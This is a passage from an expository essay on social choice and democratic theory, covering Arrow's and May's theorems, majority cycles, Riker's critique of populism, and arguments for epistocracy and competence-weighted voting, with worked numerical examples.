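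Including more people can also do harm if some of them make solutions worse. Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which agents can undo one another's work and reach deadlock. Under its assumptions, a less diverse group whose members always help beats a fully diverse group whose members are only slightly less able. He claims only that these assumptions are at least as plausible as Hong and Page's, not that the theorem describes society. He adds that Landemore's reasoning, once corrected, would favour admitting only people above some threshold of ability. Landemore and Sakai concede that Landemore never formalised or tested "numbers trump ability", and that it assumes communication costs and conflicts over values don't grow with group size.

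### Why shared values matter most

The assumption about values is the hardest to defend in politics. The agents in Hong and Page's model differ only in which solutions they can find. They all score every solution the same way, so when one of them finds an improvement, the rest agree that it is one. This is a much stronger assumption than the jury theorem makes, because jurors only have to be right more often than wrong, while Hong and Page's agents never misjudge which of two solutions is better.

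The village council from earlier shows what happens without this agreement. Ana likes the road bridge best, Boris the footbridge and Clara no bridge. If they take turns changing the plan to suit themselves, Ana will change it to a road bridge, Boris will change it to a footbridge, Clara will cancel it, and the cycle will never end. If they instead adopt only changes that all three consider improvements, at least one of them will object to any change, so the result will depend entirely on which plan they started with.

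Some political problems come close to the model. If the villagers all want the cheapest bridge that can carry a loaded lorry, they can check each proposal against that aim, and a farmer may well spot something the engineers missed. Chess puzzles also have a shared standard. *DeliChess* (2026) found that groups solving such puzzles gained more from discussion when their members' first answers had varied more in quality, but choosing different first moves made no detectable difference. These are only correlations, and weaker players may just have followed stronger ones.

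Landemore's proposal to include everyone makes the difficulty worse, because people who see a problem differently often also want different things. A farmer and a commuter may each notice facts about the river that the other would miss, but they may also disagree about what the bridge is for. Hong and Page's model shows a benefit only from differences in how people see a problem, and including everyone also brings in differences in what they want.

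Landemore doesn't expect discussion to end in unanimity, and she pairs discussion with majority voting. The council could therefore count a change as an improvement whenever two of its three members prefer it. Under the members' original rankings, the council would settle on the footbridge. But if the rankings produced Condorcet's voting paradox, every plan would lose a majority vote to some other plan, and the relay would again never end.

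## The case that there is no will of the people to follow

Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can avoid Condorcet's paradox without giving up some other desirable property. Riker based his case against a popular will on this theorem. The problem does not arise when there are only two options.

### Why two options are easy

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets three fairness conditions:

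- anonymity: if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same;
- neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too;
- positive responsiveness: a voter who moves towards an option never harms it, and breaks a tie in its favour.

The philosopher Christian List, in *Social Choice Theory*, counts a fourth condition, that the rule must handle every combination of votes.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the two sides have equal votes. If every voter switches sides, the numbers stay the same, so the result can't change. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. Under positive responsiveness, a side that then wins over one more voter wins the vote, and further votes for that side can't change this. The side with more votes therefore always wins, which is majority rule.

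Every other rule for two options breaks at least one of these conditions. A rule that requires two-thirds of the votes to lift a ban, for example, breaks neutrality, because just over a third of the votes can keep the ban. List points out that such a bias can be reasonable, as when a court presumes a defendant innocent. May's theorem is a strong argument for majority rule, but it applies only after someone has reduced the options to two.

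### A majority cycle

Suppose a country has to decide whether to ban a new technology, license it or leave it free. Its voters form three groups of equal size, with these rankings:

- the cautious: ban, license, free
- the moderates: license, free, ban
- the libertarians: free, ban, license

The libertarians' ranking makes sense for someone who thinks that licences would hand the technology to a few large firms and that this would be worse than nobody having it.

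The cautious and the libertarians prefer a ban to licensing. The cautious and the moderates prefer licensing to leaving the technology free. The moderates and the libertarians would rather leave it free than ban it. Each of these majorities contains two-thirds of the voters, and together they form a majority cycle. Whichever policy the government chooses, two-thirds of voters would prefer a particular one of the other two. A minister ordered to do what the majority wants could not obey, even though every voter has a favourite policy.

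### Arrow's five conditions

Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda had examined voting rules one at a time. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules, out of all possible ones, would meet them. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule must give a result for every possible profile. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 different profiles.
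- Social ordering: the result must be a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must do the same.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options must depend only on how voters rank those two against each other. If nobody changes their mind about "ban" and "license", the collective order of those two can't change just because some voters have come to think worse of "free".
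- Non-dictatorship: there must be no voter whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Under Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two voters and at least three options. Head-to-head majority voting fails only social ordering, and the Borda rule fails only independence.

### How the proof works

A common proof of Arrow's theorem defines a group as decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the collective ranking has that option higher, whatever everyone else thinks. By weak Pareto, the whole electorate is decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group, so some single person must be decisive.

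The proof begins by showing that power over one pair of options spreads to all the others. Suppose a group gets its way on "ban" over "license" even when everybody outside it disagrees. Its members rank the options ban, license, free, while everyone else puts "license" first and orders the other two however they like. The collective ranking puts "ban" above "license" because the group gets its way, and "license" above "free" because everyone agrees on that, so it must also put "ban" above "free". By independence, this last result depends only on how people rank "ban" against "free", and the outsiders could have ranked those two either way. The group therefore always gets its way on "ban" over "free" as well. Repeating the argument for other pairs shows that the group is decisive on all of them.

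Now take any decisive group with at least two members and divide it into northerners and southerners. Give the northerners the ranking of the cautious (ban, license, free), the southerners that of the moderates (license, free, ban) and everyone outside the group that of the libertarians (free, ban, license). The whole decisive group prefers "license" to "free", so the collective ranking does too. There are then two possibilities:

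- The collective ranking puts "license" above "ban". Only the southerners want that, so they have got their way against everyone else, which makes them decisive.
- It does not. Then "ban" is at least level with "license", which is above "free", so "ban" is above "free". Only the northerners want that, so they are decisive.

Either way, part of the group is decisive without the rest. If we keep dividing the decisive part, we eventually reach a single person, who is a dictator. The argument uses the same three rankings that produced a cycle under majority voting, so Arrow's theorem generalises Condorcet's paradox to every rule that works from rankings.

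The theorem shows only that each rule breaks some condition on at least one profile. Head-to-head majorities still produce a perfectly good ranking from many profiles.

### Strategic votes and chosen agendas

When majorities form a cycle, whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result. Suppose parliament first votes between "ban" and "license", and the winner then faces "free". The ban wins the first vote and loses the second, so the technology stays free. Each of the other two policies would win under a different order, because the option that enters last always beats the winner of the first vote.

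Voters can counter an agenda by voting insincerely. Under this agenda, the cautious get the policy they like least if everyone votes sincerely. If they vote for "license" instead of "ban" in the first round, "license" wins that round and then beats "free", so they get their second choice. The political scientist Gerry Mackie uses a three-voter example with the same structure in *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics*.

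Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that hardly any voting rule is safe from strategic voting. They considered rules that always name a single winner, accept every profile of rankings and let each of at least three options win under some profile. Unless such a rule makes one voter a dictator, there is some profile in which a voter can get a result he prefers by submitting a false ranking. One way out is to draw a single ballot at random and enact its first choice, since nobody then gains by lying, but this could hand the decision to a tiny minority.

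Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, shows both kinds of manipulation in one example, adapted from Mackie. Five members of a business school and four teetotal theologians must use the Borda rule to choose one of six drinks for a reception. The business school ranks beer first and coffee second, while the theologians rank coffee first and beer last. Coffee wins with 40 points to beer's 25. An organiser who wants alcohol then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks these just below beer, and the theologians rank them last, below beer. Beer now beats coffee by 61 points to 56, although nobody has changed their mind about beer and coffee. If the theologians notice, they can make coffee win again, by 56 to 45, by falsely ranking beer last.

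The example also shows why the Borda rule breaks Arrow's independence condition, which concerns a fixed list of options. If all ten drinks had been on the list from the start, and everyone had ranked the four extra ones last, coffee would have won 76 to 61. Moving those four drinks up people's rankings is enough to reverse the result, even if nobody changes their order of beer and coffee.

An agenda-setter has even more power when policies vary in several ways at once. Suppose Ana, Boris and Clara are dividing £100 by majority vote. Each wants as much as possible, and Ana decides what they vote on. They start with £34 for Ana and £33 each for Boris and Clara.

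| Proposal | Ana | Boris | Clara | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First | 0 | 50 | 50 | Boris and Clara |
| Second | 1 | 99 | 0 | Ana and Boris |
| Third | 99 | 0 | 1 | Ana and Clara |

Ana ends up with almost everything after three fair votes. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a general result of this kind. Suppose policies vary in two or more dimensions, and each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal point. If every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy, then a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

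An unbeatable policy, or Condorcet winner, is very rare when there is more than one dimension. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, explains that if people like compromises and a Condorcet winner exists, an arbitrarily small change in their preferences can destroy it. More dimensions create more opportunities for deals. One member of a majority can give way on an issue that matters little to her in return for something she cares about, so there is nearly always a coalition that could improve on the existing policy. But when the options lie along a single line, single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner if the number of voters is odd.

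McKelvey's theorem establishes a cycle in what majorities prefer. It does not show that a parliament will actually keep moving from one policy to the next, which Ingham treats as a separate matter. Boris and Clara might also see where Ana's agenda was leading and refuse her opening offer.

### Contradictory majorities

A related problem affects judgments as well as preferences. Suppose the village council agrees that it should build the road bridge if, and only if, the riverbank is strong enough and the village can afford it. The members then give their opinions:

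| | Is the bank strong enough? | Can the village afford it? | Should the council build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's opinions are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for building the bridge and a majority still opposes building it. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that any rule, not just majority voting, will sometimes produce collective judgments that are incomplete or contradict one another if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats members alike and treats each question in the same way.

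The council can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions, in which case it builds the bridge, or only on the conclusion, in which case it doesn't. Both methods seem fair, and the members' opinions don't settle which to use. Pettit thinks such paradoxes are a particular problem for Rousseau's model of direct democracy.

### When fair rules disagree

Rules can disagree even without a cycle, as they did for the village council. Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates as follows:

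- 40 voters: A, C, B
- 35 voters: B, C, A
- 25 voters: C, B, A

Under plurality voting, A wins with 40 first choices, even though the other 60 voters like A least. If the top two candidates go to a runoff, C drops out and B beats A by 60 to 40. In head-to-head votes, C beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35, so C is the Condorcet winner. C also wins under the Borda rule, with 125 points to 95 for B and 80 for A.

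Head-to-head voting and the Borda count both elect C here, so many people would say C is clearly the right winner. But the two rules can disagree, as another of Mackie's profiles shows. Suppose 51 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 14 rank them B, C, A. A is the first choice of a majority and so wins every head-to-head vote. The Borda rule elects B, by 114 points to 102, because 49 voters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Someone who thinks a majority should prevail will choose A, and someone who thinks a winner should be broadly acceptable may choose B. They disagree about what is fair, so recounting the ballots won't resolve their disagreement.

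### Riker's argument

Riker combined these results in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982). By "populism" he meant the belief that voting reveals what the people want and that governments should act on it. Mackie observes that this is what almost everyone means by democracy.

According to Dowding, Riker argued against two versions of the belief in a will of the people. The stronger version is that there is one correct way to represent the people's preferences. Riker replied that reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences, and that nobody can check which winner is correct because any check would itself be a voting rule.

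Riker also rejects a more modest populism, which accepts this but holds that once a country has adopted a reasonable rule, its winner counts as the people's choice. He argues that every such rule can be manipulated through the agenda or strategic voting, and that a vote count looks the same whether or not anyone has manipulated it. Even people who accept the rule therefore can't know whether its winner is the one sincere votes would have chosen. He wrote that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

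Riker still defended elections as a way to remove officials. In what he called the liberal view, voters need only this power, and officials' fear of losing office should keep them from becoming oppressive or lazy. Pierre Lemieux, who reviewed the book sympathetically for the Cato Institute in 2021, quotes Riker's description of democracy as "an intermittent and sometimes random popular veto".

The political theorist Albert Weale updated the argument in *The Will of the People: A Modern Myth* (2018), written after the British referendum on leaving the European Union. He argues that talk of a single popular will hides the variety of things people want, and that politicians use it to brush aside the institutions that hold them to account. An invented example shows how a vote between two options can hide this variety. Of 100 voters, 48 want to stay in a union, 26 would leave only if they could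 keep close trading ties, and 26 would leave only if they could cut them. If everyone who wants to leave expects to get their preferred version, "leave" wins by 52 to 48. But if both groups of leavers would rather stay than leave on the other group's terms, staying beats each version of leaving by 74 to 26. May's theorem guarantees that this vote was a fair way to choose between the two options on the ballot, but the "leave" option covered two different policies.

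Riker's conclusion that voting is empty is too strong. Votes can rule out many outcomes even when they don't settle the winner. With three candidates, anyone whom more than two-thirds of voters rank first wins by plurality, in a runoff, in head-to-head votes and under the Borda rule. It would be strange to deny that the voters wanted that person. The possibility of manipulation doesn't make every result doubtful either. Mackie accuses Riker of arguing that because we sometimes can't tell whether a result reflects sincere votes, we never can. He adds that an agenda-setter can't manipulate voters without a good idea of what they want, so their preferences can't be as hidden as Riker claims.

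### Treating votes as judgments

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn gave a different answer in *Democracy and Social Choice*, which appeared in 1986 alongside Cohen's paper. Like Cohen, they treated votes as judgments about the right policy. A rule can reliably find that policy without meeting all of Arrow's conditions. Independence is the easiest to give up, because votes about a third candidate can be useful evidence about the other two, as in Condorcet's example of Peter, Paul and Jack. Dowding notes that Riker mentions this understanding of the general will at the start of his book but never really attacks it.

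Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, objects that treating votes as judgments rather than preferences doesn't remove the difficulty. If the three groups of voters ranked policies by how well each serves the common good, their majorities would form the same cycle. This is true, but a cycle of judgments is less damaging, because at least one of the majorities must be mistaken, as in Young's crime example, whereas there may be no mistake to find when the groups just want different things.

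The epistemic reply therefore defends the claim that popular decisions can be correct, but not the claim that they express what the people want. It also helps little with choices mainly about whose interests should come first.

### Whether Riker's alternative survives

If elections reveal so little, it isn't obvious that they can remove the right people. Mackie (2003), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, argues that Riker's liberalism amounts to removing officials at random. He adds that Riker can't explain why removing them is valuable without appealing to a public good or a popular will, which Riker had rejected.

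Dowding defends Riker against the charge that he considered voting results random. By calling them arbitrary, Riker meant that they need not reflect voters' sincere preferences. Elections can still discipline politicians as long as bad ones are more likely to lose than good ones. Some good officials will lose too, but a politician who knows that corruption lowers his chances of winning has a reason to be honest.

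That is a fair defence, but it gives up much of Riker's original claim. Suppose A is already in office in the profile with 40, 35 and 25 voters. Sixty of the hundred voters rank A last, but plurality voting keeps A in power, while a runoff or head-to-head votes would remove A. Voters' power to remove a bad government therefore depends on the voting rule, just as their power to choose a good policy does. If officials who do badly tend to lose, votes must also carry some information about what voters want, or at least about what they won't put up with.

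Ingham's 2013 paper goes further, arguing that the paradoxes hurt Riker's kind of democracy more than Rousseau's. Defenders of representative government usually say that representatives should respond to what citizens want. When majorities form a cycle, it is hard to say what responding would mean, because whichever policy representatives choose, a majority prefers another. Citizens who vote on policy themselves don't have this problem, because they exercise control by making the decision, and nobody has to discover their collective will and act on it for them. Ingham concludes that if Riker is right about the popular will, the case for referendums and citizens' juries is stronger. The argument works only if citizens also control the agenda. If Ana chooses the proposals, Boris and Clara can vote on every one of them and still end up with £1 between them.

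### Whether cycles have to happen

The most common reply to Riker is that majority cycles are rare in practice. Ingham's 2018 paper argues that their rarity is irrelevant to legitimacy. He considers the principle that an election result is legitimate only if it expresses the will of the people, meaning that the people consider no other available result better. Anyone who holds this principle must apply it to imaginary elections as well as actual ones, just as a moral principle has to give sensible answers in imaginary cases.

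Ingham then imagines an election with no fraud, honest candidates, and well-informed voters with decent views. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and B wins under the Borda rule. If the will of the people is whatever a majority prefers, then B's victory is illegitimate, and any other result would have been too. Ingham finds this absurd, because everyone has behaved as good democrats should. Even if such elections are rare, the example shows that something other than a popular will must make results legitimate.

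The populist could look for a better definition of the popular will. They could require larger majorities, so that the people prefer one option to another only when three-quarters of them do. But with four options, even three-quarters majorities can form a cycle. The populist could instead use the Borda rule, which always produces at least one best option. But then the people's preference between two options could change even though no voter had changed which of the two they preferred. That violates independence, which Ingham thinks may be too strict a test for a voting rule but is a reasonable test for a definition of what the people want.

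His argument defeats the claim that a result is legitimate *only* if it expresses the popular will, but it doesn't defeat the weaker principle that governments should follow the people's will where there is one and may use any fair procedure where there isn't. How often majorities form cycles matters a great deal to anyone who holds this weaker principle.

Ingham's example also leaves open what does make a result legitimate. In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn accept that people's aims for a collective decision will conflict, as Arrow's theorem suggests, and they look for legitimacy in how the decision is made and justified. On this approach, a government that imposes licensing when majorities form a cycle can't say that the people demanded it, but it can explain which aims it put first and why, and critics can challenge those reasons.

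### What it costs to drop a condition

Arrow's theorem leaves open which of his conditions to give up. List reports that most social choice theorists have moved on from the early gloomy reading of the theorem and now study the gains and losses from giving up each one.

Giving up unrestricted domain means promising good results only when voters' rankings are similar enough, for example when they are single-peaked. Majority voting then works well, but nobody can guarantee that voters' rankings will be that similar.

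Relaxing social ordering does not help much. The

 collective ranking could be allowed to be inconsistent about ties, as long as it stays consistent about which options are strictly better. Gibbard proved that if the other conditions except non-dictatorship still hold, power must then belong to a fixed group whose members each have a veto. That group can be the whole electorate, which at least treats voters equally, but then any voter can block a change to the status quo, just as one member of the village council could prevent either bridge.

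Unanimous wishes can be a poor guide, although weak Pareto, which only requires society to respect them, seems impossible to reject. For example, two men may both want to fight a duel because each wrongly expects to win. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen found a deeper problem, using the example of a prude and a lewd man who disagree about *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The lewd man's first choice is for the prude to read it, and his second is to read it himself. The prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have the lewd man enjoy it. If each man may decide about his own reading, then the lewd man reading it beats nobody reading it, and nobody reading it beats the prude reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so respecting their unanimous wish completes a cycle. Dropping weak Pareto would allow for personal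 rights, but it does little to support the idea of a popular will, since a rule could then ignore what everybody wants.

Most real voting rules break independence, but recent work suggests that the violations may be modest. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, measured how badly several rules break it. Using rankings from 1,070 Scottish local elections, they removed one candidate at a time and checked how much the order of the others changed. The Borda rule was consistently the most stable of the five rules tested, and its results also fitted majority preferences best. However, the Scottish voters had cast their ballots under a rule other than Borda, so they had no reason to misstate their preferences as the theologians did when they ranked beer last. Sana and colleagues also describe a proposal by the economist Eric Maskin to weaken independence,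 so that the comparison of two candidates may also depend on how many others a voter places between them. Maskin treats that number as a sign of how strongly the voter feels, and showed that his weaker condition helps to single out the Borda rule. Dowding's drinks example gives good reason to doubt that sign, because four extra bottles made the business school's preference for beer look much stronger.

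Nobody proposes giving up non-dictatorship, so the remaining escape is to collect more than rankings. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's, and so his framework has no place for how strongly people feel. Sen argued that this restriction causes much of the trouble, at least for someone trying to judge which policy is best for society. Suppose an official could measure how well off each group of voters would be under each technology policy, on a shared scale from 0 to 100:

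| | Ban | License | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cautious | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| The moderates | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| The libertarians | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 150 | 160 | 150 |
| Worst-off group | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The rankings are the same ones that formed the cycle, but the extra information lets the official compare the policies without producing a cycle. Licensing produces the highest total, while a ban is best for whichever group does worst. There is still a moral disagreement about whether to maximise the total or protect the worst-off, but people can at least argue about it openly.

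Similar reasoning suggests giving more votes to people with more at stake. List cites a proof by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that, with two options, total welfare is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. Clara, whose house stands where the footbridge would land, would then have more say than Boris. But someone has to find out how much each person has at stake, and villagers who know that strong feelings earn extra votes have a reason to exaggerate them.

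## The case for giving informed people more weight

A society could weight votes by what people know instead of by what they have at stake. This would be a form of epistocracy, in which better-informed people have more political power. Its supporters need not share Riker's doubts about the popular will. In *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan says some policies are plainly popular, such as the US pension scheme, Social Security. He worries that the public often wants policies because it is mistaken about what they would do.

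### Why voters may not learn

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that most voters have little reason to study politics, an idea economists call rational ignorance. Suppose a voter would be £10,000 better off under the better candidate, and there is a one in a million chance that her vote decides the election. Choosing correctly is then worth a penny to her on average, which is too little to justify an evening reading manifestos.

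Her vote is worth more if she cares about everyone else. If the better candidate would bring £100 to each of 50 million people, the same one-in-a-million chance is worth £5,000 to the country. But she will almost certainly never see her vote make that difference, so this may not persuade her to read the manifestos either.

Caplan thinks ignorance doesn't fully explain voters' mistaken beliefs. In Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), he points out that people who know almost nothing about immigration could simply admit it, yet many hold confident views and get angry when someone disagrees. He suggests that people believe what feels good when being wrong doesn't hurt them. Someone who underestimates the dangers of heavy drinking may ruin his life, but misjudging the effects of immigration would barely change it. Caplan calls this rational irrationality and compares it to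 pollution, because one person's error does no noticeable harm but millions of people making it can produce a bad law.

### Whether voters' errors cancel out

Ignorance might do little harm if voters' errors were random. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that individual errors tend to cancel out in a large population, an idea often called the miracle of aggregation. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 voters know the right answer and the other 9,000 toss coins. The right answer should get about 5,500 votes, and chance will rarely shift that total by more than 100, so the informed tenth decides the result.

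Now suppose the 9,000 lean slightly the wrong way, so each has a 40% chance of being right. The right answer then gets only about 4,600 votes and is almost sure to lose. Caplan (2007) objects in *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters* that the miracle works only if errors are random.

To find out whether they are, Caplan, in *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure*, used a 1996 survey that put the same 37 questions to 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 economists with doctorates. Many questions asked whether a given factor was a major reason (2 points), a minor reason (1) or no reason (0) why the economy was not doing better. The table gives some average scores. The last column gives the estimated gap between a typical member of the public and an economist with the same income, job security, education, party, ideology, age, race and sex.

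| Possible reason | Public | Economists | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.53 | 0.14 | 1.12 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.56 | 1.61 | −0.06 |

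After these controls, being an economist still made a statistically significant difference on 31 of the 37 questions. In the paper version of *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan sorts the public's errors into four biases: people distrust markets, undervalue dealings with foreigners, confuse prosperity with employment, and think the economy is in worse shape than it is.

Income had almost no effect on what people believed, which suggests that they were not just defending their own interests. Caplan finds this worrying because public-spirited voters who share a mistake may all support a policy that makes everyone poorer, whereas selfish voters with mistaken beliefs would disagree about who gains from it.

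The survey is good evidence that the public's views differ from economists' views in a consistent direction, but this difference shows public error only if the economists are right. Caplan's controls address the suspicion that economists' views merely reflect their wealth or right-wing politics, but they can't remove errors that economists learn from one another. Almost all the economists surveyed thought trade agreements were good for the economy. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Trade may still have made the country richer overall, but the public's fear for jobs looks more reasonable than it did in 1996. Some questions, such as whether executives earn "too much", also depend partly on values. Caplan himself wrote that the overall effect of mistaken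 beliefs on policy remained uncertain.

### Brennan's competence principle

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that incompetent voting is unjust as well as harmful. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines a jury that ignores the trial and convicts anyway, one that convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and one that convicts a man for being Muslim. He argues that no state may enforce such verdicts, even against a defendant who happens to be guilty. Under his competence principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects greatly, through a decision made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made by anyone in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Elections also lead to major decisions that the state imposes by force, so Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to competent voters.

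The jury analogy is weaker than it looks. Brennan counts an electorate as incompetent if, for example, most voters know nothing and choose at random. But in the example above, nine-tenths of the voters toss coins and the result is still almost certain to be right. If the principle applies to each voter, it rules out a very reliable procedure. If it applies to the electorate as a whole, Brennan has to show that the electorate is unreliable. Widespread ignorance doesn't show this, though shared errors of the kind Caplan describes would.

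Brennan also has to answer Estlund's point that knowing more than others doesn't entitle anyone to rule. In a comment at Econlib (2011), he replied that he needs only the claim that incompetence is a reason to deny someone power over others. This answers the charge that he wants experts to rule, but someone would still have to decide who is incompetent. Brennan accepts that reasonable people could object to any such decision. He therefore claims only that restricting the vote would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

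### Forms of epistocracy

Epistocrats have proposed several ways to give knowledge more influence:

- Plural votes: everyone can vote, but some people get extra votes. John Stuart Mill proposed this in 1861, and many British graduates had a second vote until the late 1940s. Caplan likes the idea because educated people's views are closer to economists'.
- Tests: only people who pass an exam on politics and basic social science can vote.
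- A lottery followed by training: a random draw selects a small group of citizens, who study the issues and then vote for everyone. Lopez Guerra (2021) defends this both against democrats and against epistocrats who doubt that it would produce competent voters.
- A "simulated oracle": everyone votes, takes a quiz and gives details such as age, race and income. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and the government acts on the estimate.

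Caplan also suggests letting a council of economists strike down laws it considers uneconomical. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that well-designed representative democracy is a special kind of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, because it can put unusually competent people in charge of policy while avoiding the standard objections to epistocracy. A member of a parliament of 500 is far more likely to cast a deciding vote than a citizen, and so has more reason to study the question.

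### The best weights

If everyone's competence were known, mathematics would settle how much weight each vote should have. Suppose the village must choose between two bridges that seem equally likely to be the right choice. A voter with competence p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to vote for the road bridge if it is right as if it is wrong, so a vote for it multiplies the odds in its favour by that amount. A vote for the footbridge divides the odds by the same amount. If voters' errors are independent, we can multiply all these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each vote the weight

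log [p / (1 − p)]

The option with the larger total weight is more likely to be right. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982, as did Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman in 1984.

A voter who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that their choice is correct by 9, and one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. The expert therefore outweighs five of the weaker voters who all agree, because together they multiply the odds by about 7.6, but not six, who multiply them by about 11.4.

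A simple majority vote needs 41 such voters, not six, to be as reliable as the expert, because six people who are each right 60% of the time rarely all agree. The majority is right with probability 0.898 in a group of 39 and 0.903 in a group of 41.

The best weights also improve Young's central bank committee, which has two judges who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. With equal votes, the committee is right with probability 0.877. With the best weights, the two better judges decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. The two better judges are both right with probability 0.81 and disagree with probability 0.18, and a majority of the other three is right with probability 0.648, so the committee is right with probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927.

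This is a better argument for plural votes than for tests. Anyone who is even slightly better than chance gets a positive weight, whereas a test would deny some of them a vote. People who do worse than chance get a negative weight, so the state would count their ballots for the side they voted against, which voters seem unlikely to accept.

### Finding out who is competent

Nobody knows each voter's competence, and misjudging it can make decisions worse. Suppose five council members are each right 60% of the time, and the council gives a sixth member the weight of someone who is right 90% of the time. His vote then always decides the outcome. If he is no better than the others, the council is right only 60% of the time, whereas a majority of the other five would be right 68% of the time. The formula also overvalues a group of experts who share a mistake, because it treats each of them as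 a separate source of evidence.

Even people with a good record of forecasting other subjects may forecast a new technology poorly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, about the future of AI. Both groups thought it unlikely that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced in July 2025 that their systems had done so. The superforecasters had thought it even less likely than the specialists had, so giving more weight to people with the best records would have made this forecast worse. One result doesn't show that the specialists are better in general, but it shows how hard it can be to choose between two groups of experts.

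In *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, Manfredi (2026) proposes measuring competence separately for each decision. Participants write multiple-choice questions about the issue and rate one another's questions for accuracy, clarity and bias. Each person then answers a few questions that they neither wrote nor reviewed. Wrong answers lose marks so that guessing gains nothing on average. The score determines the weight of the person's vote, with upper and lower limits so that nobody can dominate.

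Manfredi proves that if competence varies and better judges get more weight, the average weighted vote becomes more accurate. Suppose half the voters are right 70% of the time and the other half 40%. If all votes count equally, the right option gets 55% of the vote on average. If the better judges' votes count three times as much, it gets 62.5%.

But a better average vote doesn't always produce a more reliable decision. Suppose 100 voters are right 60% of the time and one is right 65% of the time. Giving all the weight to that one voter improves the average vote but cuts the chance of a correct decision from about 98% to 65%. Manfredi acknowledges that his theorem doesn't guarantee greater reliability, but he finds gains in reliability in calculations for 501 voters and ten-question tests, mostly where average competence is close to one half.

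He also assumes that one of two options is correct, that votes are sincere and independent, and that a good test score indicates good judgment about the decision. He leaves open what happens if people write or rate questions to favour their own side, and he hasn't tried the procedure on real voters.

Voters could instead choose how much weight their own votes carry. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, studies online organisations whose members vote with tradable tokens. He finds that letting members use only some of their votes compares well with letting them delegate their votes. But he assumes that voters know exactly how likely they are to be right and that they all want the correct decision. If Caplan is right that people are often most confident where they know least, the voters who should hold back would be the least likely to do so.

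### When informed voters have other biases

Even a perfect test of knowledge might select worse voters. Estlund's demographic objection is that the people who pass may come disproportionately from some social groups, and may share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, generalise this with a medical comparison. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people already at high risk. Similarly, knowledge could improve everyone's voting while the people who acquire it still vote worse than average.

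Suppose a town votes on a housing policy, and half its voters are well-off. Without relevant knowledge, the well-off are right 30% of the time and the others 65% of the time. Knowledge raises everyone's chance of being right by ten percentage points. If 80% of the well-off and 20% of the others pass a test of it, the average voter who passes is right 47% of the time, while the average voter in the whole town is right 52.5% of the time. With enough independent voters, a majority of the whole town would almost certainly choose the right policy, and a majority of those who passed would almost certainly choose the wrong one.

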